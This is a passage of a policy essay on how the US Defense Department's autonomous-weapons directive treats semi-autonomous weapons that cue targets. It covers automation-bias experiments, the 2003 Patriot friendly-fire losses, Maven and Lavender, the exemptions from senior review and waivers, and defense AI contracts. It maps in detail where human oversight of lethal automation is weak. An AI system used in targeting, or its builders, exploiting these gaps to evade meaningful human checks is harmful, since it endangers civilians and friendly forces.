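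The students decided much faster with the ranking than without it. They took about as long when it was wrong as when it was right, so the conflicting intelligence does not seem to have made them stop and check. They also gave significantly more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain show the numbers of right and wrong answers only in a chart, and their statistical test is meant for pairs of answers from the same people, but each student apparently saw only one kind of recommendation. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than its exact strength.

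The result is relevant to cueing because many of the students accepted the bad recommendation even though they had enough information to reject it. They were also choosing from a ranked list, which gives some support to Sharkey's worry about the pull of the top entry. But they were students with 90 minutes' training on a paper mock-up, and they were choosing missiles for a target that somebody else had already picked.

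Cummings and Guerlain responded by taking the recommendation out of the next prototype. The software would still rule out missiles that could not reach the target, but the controller would choose among the rest without a ranking. They also cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with computer advice did better than pilots without it when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless the advice is perfectly reliable, a display should present information and not recommend an action. On a drone operator's display, that would favor a box labeled "tank" over a message to attack the tank.

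Time pressure may make operators rely more on automation. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested this for missile strike planning in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Participants used the software more often under pressure, but there was no statistically significant change in how they solved the problem.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment on a task closer to target cueing. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and asked them to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. Participants had a guide to distinguishing features, such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten scored rounds in which they had seven or ten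 seconds to answer and part of each aircraft was hidden.

Each participant first answered alone. In most rounds a "team member" then made a recommendation, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. Horowitz and Kahn described this team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

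Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received a recommendation. That figure is not an estimate of *b*, because some switches corrected a mistake and participants who already agreed with the recommendation had no answer to change. After AI advice, the participants least familiar with AI switched 19 per cent of the time, those with moderate familiarity 29 per cent, and the most familiar 22 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

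The experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone through training, so it cannot show that a short introduction to AI makes operators more credulous than no introduction at all. Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, which is little better than chance. Taking advice may be sensible for someone who is guessing, so some of this switching was not blameworthy bias.

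### West Point cadets

Some data now support Horowitz's view that training keeps military operators careful, although he helped to produce them. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets volunteered from the 529 taking a compulsory course, for a tiny amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

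The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against the guide. When the AI advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the members of the public in 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

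The cadets also seemed to respond to the right information about the adviser. Over all rounds they switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing as when it was still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), and almost as often for an AI adviser as for a human one. The public's answers hardly varied with either factor.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI and military decisions may explain the gap, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, with 77 per cent of practice answers right against 52 per cent for the public. The two groups also took the test three years apart, in 2022 and 2025, and many people first used an AI chatbot in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the date should not matter much, because recognizing a wing shape does not depend on technological knowledge. That argument is reasonable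 for the first answer but less so for the decision to trust an algorithm.

The 8.3 per cent figure is also lower than the share of wrong advice that the cadets ended up agreeing with, because Kahn and colleagues counted participants as following wrong advice only if they switched to it. If a cadet mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy and the AI then called it an enemy too, the cadet had no reason to switch, and the case did not count as automation bias. With a real weapon, the aircraft would be just as much at risk as if the cadet had switched.

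The published averages allow a rough estimate of the whole effect. If the cadets' first answers were as good as their practice answers, 23 per cent of them were wrong. With only two possible answers, a wrong first answer always matches wrong advice. Adding the 8 per cent who switched, the cadets would have agreed with about 31 per cent of wrong advice. They would have agreed with about 88 per cent of right advice, 77 per cent because they already had the answer and 11 per cent because they switched. In the 100-cue example, these rates would lead to about 77 attacks, of which six, or 8 per cent, would be wrong. That is much better than the hurried operator's result but much worse than the careful operator's. The same method suggests that the young members of the public accepted wrong advice about as often as right advice, so their review would not have lowered the share of attacks that were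 wrong. Time limits probably made both groups less accurate than they were during practice, so the true rates may be worse.

The same way of counting affects the finding on algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that participants rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups, and conclude that ignoring good advice is much more common than following bad advice. But they counted about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests they included participants who were right from the start and kept their answer. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. The 45 per cent figure is probably a poor guide to how often soldiers would refuse a good cue.

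In other respects, the experiment made wrong advice easier to reject than a cueing weapon would. Participants formed their own opinion before receiving the AI's advice, whereas a drone operator usually sees the box first. The advice was also wrong half the time, which may have kept some participants on their guard. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when the machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This suggests that an operator who has seen 200 correct boxes in a row is less likely to notice that the next one is wrong.

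Kahn and colleagues also left the harder rounds out of their main analysis, because one feature was completely hidden and participants could not tell whether the advice was right. Leaving them out was sound, but it removes the case that matters most to the critics, where the operator has a label and a poor picture. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, since participants who received no advice could not revise their answers. The results are still the best evidence for the defenders' view that trained people can resist a wrong recommendation, at least when they can check it.

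### The Patriot losses of 2003

Operators have fewer means of checking a cue in combat. The software of Patriot, an American air defense system, tracks objects in the sky and classifies them, for example as aircraft or ballistic missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on and off with Patriot since the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The directive, which is newer than Patriot, would class the first mode as semi-autonomous and the second as operator-supervised autonomous.

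During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, within their rules for self-defense, and killed the pilot and navigator.

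The crew could check the machine's classification with an electronic friend-or-foe query, but the Tornado did not respond, most likely because its equipment had lost power without warning the pilot or navigator. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Scharre and Horowitz's fighter pilot relies on much the same checks.

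The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry also blamed the software's criteria and the crew's training. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a Tornado descending to land met them. Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting might therefore have saved the Tornado even if the crew had learned nothing new.

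This crew may not have approved a cue in the directive's sense. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew decided to launch the missile and did so, but Hawley traces both losses to the Army's habit of using automatic mode. If Patriot was in automatic mode, the crew's mistake was failing to stop the system. Either way, the crew accepted a wrong classification that they had the authority to question.

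The second loss is more relevant to approval steps. After the Tornado was shot down, Hawley writes, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch, so they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. No missile could launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. Then interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer controlling several batteries, ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a launch. Because the software was in automatic mode, the order caused a missile to fire. The missile flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker, and detected and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

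The commanders had added a human decision to the process, but the person who made it did not know what they were deciding. On paper, the launch followed a human order. The 2023 directive's example of a clear interface, which separates the operator's actions from the system's, is aimed at this kind of confusion.

### What the Patriot record can measure

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in that campaign, of which nine hit ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an assessment of how the Army had designed the system around its operators, gives the friendly-fire rate as 18 per cent. Its similarity to the 19 per cent of wrong attacks by the hurried operator in the example is a coincidence. The 11 engagements include only classifications that led to a launch, so working out how often crews rejected a wrong classification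 would also require the number of false tracks that did not lead to a launch.

The Defense Science Board (2005) adds that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one in the 2003 Iraq war, which made even good software likely to mislead its operators. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If, for illustration, the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and almost a third of its warnings would have been wrong. Crews would have needed to treat each warning with suspicion, but they had learned to trust the software. The board described the operating protocol as largely automatic, suited to heavy missile attacks and poorly matched to this war, and recommended more operator involvement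 and control.

Hawley, too, blames the Army more than the operators. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operator training did not cover this. Units put inexperienced soldiers in key positions, and training consisted mostly of rote drills. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley argues that the crews did what the Army had taught them and that automation bias was the predictable result.

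He wrote in 2017 that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto" fully automated, which bears directly on the directive's classes. He also reports that the department had never clearly defined its requirement for "positive human control", and that officials and developers claimed to meet it even with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. His argument concerns crews who supervise an automatic process more than crews who approve single targets, but it also applies to the hurried operator in the example.

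Hawley credits the Army with accepting after 2003 that the system can be wrong, adding oversight to engagement decisions, and using incidents like those in Iraq to teach trainees to question the software's classifications. But the courses did not become much longer, and he still considered them too short for such a complicated job. Training alone may not solve the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, concludes from aviation that a system's interface contributes to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

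Operators who are more skeptical of a machine do not always make better decisions. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment. Under a rule that machines may only propose targets and people must approve them, the system would not have proposed the airliner, but the crew would still have been free to attack it.

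### Maven and the pace of approval

The Maven Smart System combines images and other data to help people identify targets. According to an account passed on by Kahn and colleagues, units such as the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it before 2026 to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. In the same account, 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

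Taken literally, the figures mean that each person now does the work of a hundred. Much of that work was surely collecting and passing on information, which machines can do without affecting anyone's judgment. But the figures do not show how much time people have left to look at each target, or how often the software's identifications are right. "Comparable" performance by a small team could mean that it hits as many targets, makes as few mistakes, or both.

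Accounts of the war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026 have the same gap. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report from March, write that US Central Command used Maven extensively and that senior commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. They consider such software a key part of how the United States was able to attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short time. This is second-hand evidence of speed, and they do not report how many proposed targets commanders rejected or how many approved targets were mistakes.

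A published approval rate alone would not show whether operators reject wrong cues. In the example, the careful operator approves 78 of 100 cues and the hurried one 94, so the two are easy to tell apart. But if the software improved until 95 of its 100 cues were right, the careful operator would approve about 91 and the hurried one about 95. An official who knew only that a unit approves more than nine cues in ten could not tell which kind of operator it had. The rate at which operators refuse cues that someone else knows to be wrong is more informative. A unit could measure it as the experimenters did, by mixing deliberate errors into an exercise and counting the refusals.

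### Lavender and the accepted level of error

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to Israel's war in Gaza, but the war has shaped the debate about hurried approval more than any American example. The Israeli military has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early press reports said that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. If so, their approval was a very weak check on the system's recommendations.

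Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote that summarizes contested reporting, and they do not try to resolve the controversy themselves.

Under their explanation, the commander causes the errors rather than the operator, but the strikes are no more accurate. Suppose a commander allows attacks on anyone the software labels a combatant with at least 80 per cent confidence (an invented figure), and the confidence scores are accurate. Among people who score exactly 80, one in five is not a combatant. An operator who applies the rule conscientiously will approve attacks on these non-combatants, even without hurrying or automation bias.

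Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that standing procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. Experiments on individuals cannot detect this kind of error, because the participants decide for themselves how much to trust the advice.

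## What the semi-autonomous label changes in oversight

Most of the directive's technical requirements apply to every weapon it covers. The semi-autonomous label mainly affects who checks that a service has met them, because a weapon with that label does not need approval from top Pentagon officials. The directive has no test of how well operators check cues, so any assurance that they check them well has to come from what officials do before a weapon reaches the troops.

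### The flow chart and the two approvals

The Department of Defense put a one-page flow chart in the 2023 directive to help officials work out whether a weapon needs senior review. It starts when someone proposes an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, or a modification of one, for formal development or fielding. One question is whether an earlier senior approval already covers the weapon, or whether it is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". Three more questions cover autonomous weapons that are exempt:

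- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, and fire only at equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

If the answer to any of the chart's four questions is yes, the weapon follows the ordinary acquisition rules. Otherwise it goes to senior review, and if the reviewers refuse approval, the chart ends with "Do not develop or field the system."

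The four-mode drone would not need senior review if it had only its marking, picking and yes-or-no modes, because an operator would approve every target. Adding the countdown mode makes senior review necessary even if crews hardly ever use that mode, because the directive requires approval for weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation".

The countdown drone could still avoid review if it fell under another exemption. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the word "defending" in the exemption for uncrewed vehicles is "doing a ton of work". Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. His example was a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon, which could fight a tank formation it happened to come near. The exemption covers only attacks on equipment, but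 tanks usually have people inside. An official would have to interpret "defending" very broadly to cover a drone that goes looking for tanks.

Three officials conduct a senior review before formal development, and three do so again before fielding. The first three are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. Formal development starts at a decision called Milestone B in large programs and after the preliminary design review in others. Laboratory work and field experiments come earlier, and Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover that phase. Fielding means giving troops a weapon, including a prototype, for operational use.

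Before formal development, the reviewers check that:

- the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment;
- the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intends;
- the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- the design guards against failure, tampering and cyberattack;
- the service has plans for testing and for following the department's AI ethics principles;
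- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before fielding, the reviewers check that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not behave as intended. The service must have demonstrated that the interface, doctrine and training together let operators exercise judgment. It must also have a completed legal review and a way to monitor changes in the weapon's data and surroundings that could make the weapon fail.

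### What still binds a cueing weapon

A cueing weapon that does not need senior review must still meet the directive's general rules. Its hardware and software must be rigorously tested in realistic conditions, including checks for unanticipated behavior. The service must obtain a legal review and certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment. Trained operators must also be able to readily understand the interface. The table compares these duties with those for a weapon that needs senior review.

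| Check | Weapon intended only for semi-autonomous use | Weapon that needs senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to develop and field | Ordinary acquisition officials | The same, plus three senior officials each time |
| Testing | The service tests the weapon in realistic conditions | The same, and the reviewers check the plans and then the results |
| Legal review | The service obtains it | The same, in coordination with the department's general counsel |
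| Operators | The service certifies their training | The same, and the reviewers check that interface and training allow judgment |
| Risk to non-targets | No separate senior check | The reviewers check how the design and planned use account for it |
| Substantially new targeting software | Further testing | Further testing and a new senior review |

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that "covered" semi-autonomous weapons also need senior review. This wording is less precise than the directive's, which exempts semi-autonomous weapons from that review unless they have an autonomous mode.

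The row on operators matters most for cueing. In the 100-cue example, the hurried operator and the careful one could both hold valid training certificates. The directive's general rules do not require anyone to measure how often operators refuse a wrong cue, though a service could include this in its testing. The fielding review does not specifically call for it either, but reviewers could ask for it when they check whether operators can exercise judgment.

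Testers also have to decide what counts as an error. The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". If the software labels a family's van as a military truck and the operator approves the attack, a tester could record a successful engagement because the operator intended to hit that vehicle. The better reading is that the attack was unintended because nobody intended to attack a family. A service that followed the narrower reading could report good results for a display even if its operators approved nearly every target it showed them.

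### Who decides that the label applies

The directive tells the under secretary for acquisition to make sure that department guidance requires a written record when a weapon is exempt from senior review. Before formal development and again before fielding, officials should record their determination that the weapon's intended use falls within an exemption. The directive does not specify who signs the record, how much reasoning it must contain, or whether anyone outside the program reads it. In 2023, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic asked for clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs a review. The department's working group can advise on this if a service or agency asks, but they are not required to consult it.

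Much of that record depends on the word "intended". A weapon like the Altius could attack on its own, but officials can record that they intend only semi-autonomous use if a software lock stops it from firing without approval. Their case is much weaker if the operator can select the autonomous mode from a menu.

Intentions can change after a weapon is fielded, so the directive requires combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, to use it consistently with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. They must also ensure that nobody uses or modifies it in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval. A unit would therefore need senior review before removing the lock. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on somebody noticing a changed software setting.

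In a war, the unit might ask for a waiver of the senior review. Any of the four officials who take part in these reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to grant one "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver does not remove the directive's separate requirements for testing, training and legal review. Human Rights Watch counts the waiver among the directive's loopholes. A cueing weapon does not need a waiver, but its autonomous successor might, even if only one setting differs.

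### Maven and cues from outside the weapon

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover a surveillance drone that finds a tank and passes its position to an artillery crew. The larger question is whether it covers the Maven Smart System, which produces cues for much of the US military. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official said at a September 2026 conference that the system had more than 100,000 users.

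CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how targeting works on screen. Computer-vision models find potential targets in live satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around each. The user selects one and compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could strike it. An algorithm can rank these options. The user then orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same system. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

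Maven carries no weapon, and people also use it for work such as planning and sharing intelligence with allies, which is a decent argument for leaving it outside the directive. The argument for including it is that a user can go from detection to ordering a strike without leaving the program. General Chris Donahue, who led the Army corps that used Maven to help Ukraine, agreed that it was a weapons system, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. His description is not a ruling on whether the directive covers Maven.

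If Maven falls outside the directive, the directive's rules on interfaces, testing and training would not apply to the screen where the operator accepts or refuses a cue. Suppose a user accepts a box around a building in Maven and orders a missile strike. The rules cover the missile, which is a semi-autonomous weapon because a person selected its target, but they would not cover Maven. An officer quoted in Manson's book describes agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'"

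Bringing Maven under the directive would not necessarily lead to senior review, because as long as a person chose every target, Maven would probably be semi-autonomous and therefore exempt. The directive's requirements on testing, interfaces and training would still apply, and these are the most relevant to an operator saying "accept" three times in a row.

Pentagon officials have mostly answered questions about such software by saying who makes the decision. In spring 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). An official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Horowitz had written in 2025 that the directive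 does not require a human in the loop. Even if both officials described current practice accurately, their statements do not settle whether the directive covers Maven.

Other rules do apply to this kind of software. The law of war applies to every strike, and commanders are accountable for their targeting decisions. A department instruction on software also took effect on September 8, 2026. It requires human review when AI-generated code changes safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That review checks how developers write software and does not show whether a user can recognize a wrong detection.

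A strike on an elementary school in Iran in February 2026 shows why errors early in the targeting process matter. Iranian state media put the number of children killed at 168 or more, while a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV gave an estimate of 120. Some congressional Democrats have asked whether AI was partly at fault, but nobody has publicly established that it was. NOTUS reports that the United States hit the school by mistake because of reportedly outdated data that labeled it a military facility. If so, the mistake was in the target data before anyone chose a weapon, and even perfect testing of the missile would not have prevented the strike.

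### What is public about the reviews

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver. Another possible explanation is that a service designed a weapon to wait for an operator's approval, which would make it semi-autonomous and exempt it from review without a waiver.

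After the 2023 revision, the department stopped giving even this much information. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss any particular weapon. One senior expert said the review process had started but the details were "not unclassified". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. The public therefore does not know how many weapons the senior officials have reviewed or refused.

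Congress has added three reporting requirements in recent defense laws, according to the Congressional Research Service. The secretary must notify the defense committees of changes to the directive within 30 days, report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of waivers. These reports need not be public. The annual report covers autonomous weapons, so a service that classes a drone as semi-autonomous probably keeps it out of that report as well as the senior review.

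### The shrinking checks that remain

For a weapon exempt from senior review, the main check from outside its service is likely to be the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under the directive, the office approves operational test plans for major programs and any others it oversees, evaluates whether those weapons have met the testing standards, and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. A cheap drone that the office does not oversee may depend entirely on its own service's tests.

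*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, though Congress can change the request. If the cut went through, the formal testing duties would stay the same, but the office would have far less money to check that they were met. This would probably weaken oversight of cueing weapons more than oversight of weapons with an autonomous mode, which three senior officials would still review. Those officials also rely on test results, so oversight of weapons with an autonomous mode would suffer too.

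Other safeguards are also under pressure to move faster. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a memorandum on counter-drone weapons from Hegseth's department. Under the memorandum, legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the information they need, and services should not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same use unless something important has changed. Reusing good test data is sensible, and the memorandum does not change the rules on operational use. But a detector that works over a desert base may perform worse over a city, so much depends on what officials accept as the same use.

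Hegseth's Project Agincourt, which is preparing a new military command for autonomous warfare, goes further. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that it will prototype an acquisition process that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding. In a November 2026 memorandum obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the project's leaders set an end-of-year deadline for talks with Congress on the command's proposed acquisition powers. The directive's testing duties apply "regardless of the acquisition pathway", so on paper a faster process does not remove them. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that the update of the directive ordered in June could itself compress testing or curtail human judgment (Gallego, 2026).

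### The label in company contracts

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons now also matters to companies that don't make weapons. Anthropic's Claude was the language model inside Maven, and an official quoted in Manson's book said language models made targeting there five times faster. Anthropic's terms barred fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. CSIS reports that when the contract was renegotiated in 2026, the Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with permission for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which obliges defense vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Anthropic went to court.

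Anthropic's limits did not prevent Claude's use for target cueing. Lyngaas, citing several sources familiar with US operations, reports that Claude sifted data in the Iran war to flag potential targets for commanders. If commanders chose the targets, this use was allowed under a ban on fully autonomous weapons, however quickly they chose.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon around the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, and Google and SpaceX also agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. For all these companies, the label's effect depends on their contract terms. A term that allows any lawful use gives the directive little contractual force, because the directive is department policy and a use can breach policy without breaking the law. A promise to follow department policy would bring the directive's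 classes into the contract, though the Pentagon could then change what was promised by rewriting the directive. Neither term would restrict target cueing unless the contract separately specified what an operator must check.

A company that interprets the label more strictly than the Pentagon also has little power to enforce its interpretation. The June memorandum calls for contract clauses that ensure no company can block the use of an AI system or disable it. It also directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

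### Whether the ordinary rules are enough

The department defends the exemption by arguing that every weapon already goes through extensive testing and review, and that the directive requires ["something more"](Department of Defense) only where a machine may choose targets on its own.

Requiring senior review for every guided missile with a seeker would also be a poor use of three top officials' time. Horowitz told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, and troops have good reason to reject a weapon that hits the wrong things. He still wants Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

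Critics can answer that a reliable weapon does not ensure a careful operator. Ordinary testing had found the fault in Patriot's software, but the knowledge never reached the crews. Senior review might not have helped, since the directive exempts supervised air defense systems of this kind. The case supports stronger ordinary rules for cueing weapons more than sending them all to the under secretaries for review.

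In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a draft defense bill that would write the existing review process into law, require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and set up a repository of failures and near misses. Liang describes the bill's prospects as uncertain, and the House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Whether the record-keeping requirement would apply to a weapon that only cues targets depends on which systems the final text covers.

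To help settle the disagreement, the written determinations that exempt weapons as semi-autonomous would be more useful to publish than a count of senior reviews, which would leave out cueing weapons because they skip those reviews. The published determinations would omit secret details but include each weapon's modes and what its operator sees. It would also help to publish the share of planted wrong cues that operators refused in exercises, and the number of mistaken attacks and near misses after fielding. The ordinary rules would look sufficient if operators in realistic conditions refused most of the planted errors. If they approved most of them, the exemption would be covering weapons whose human check barely works.
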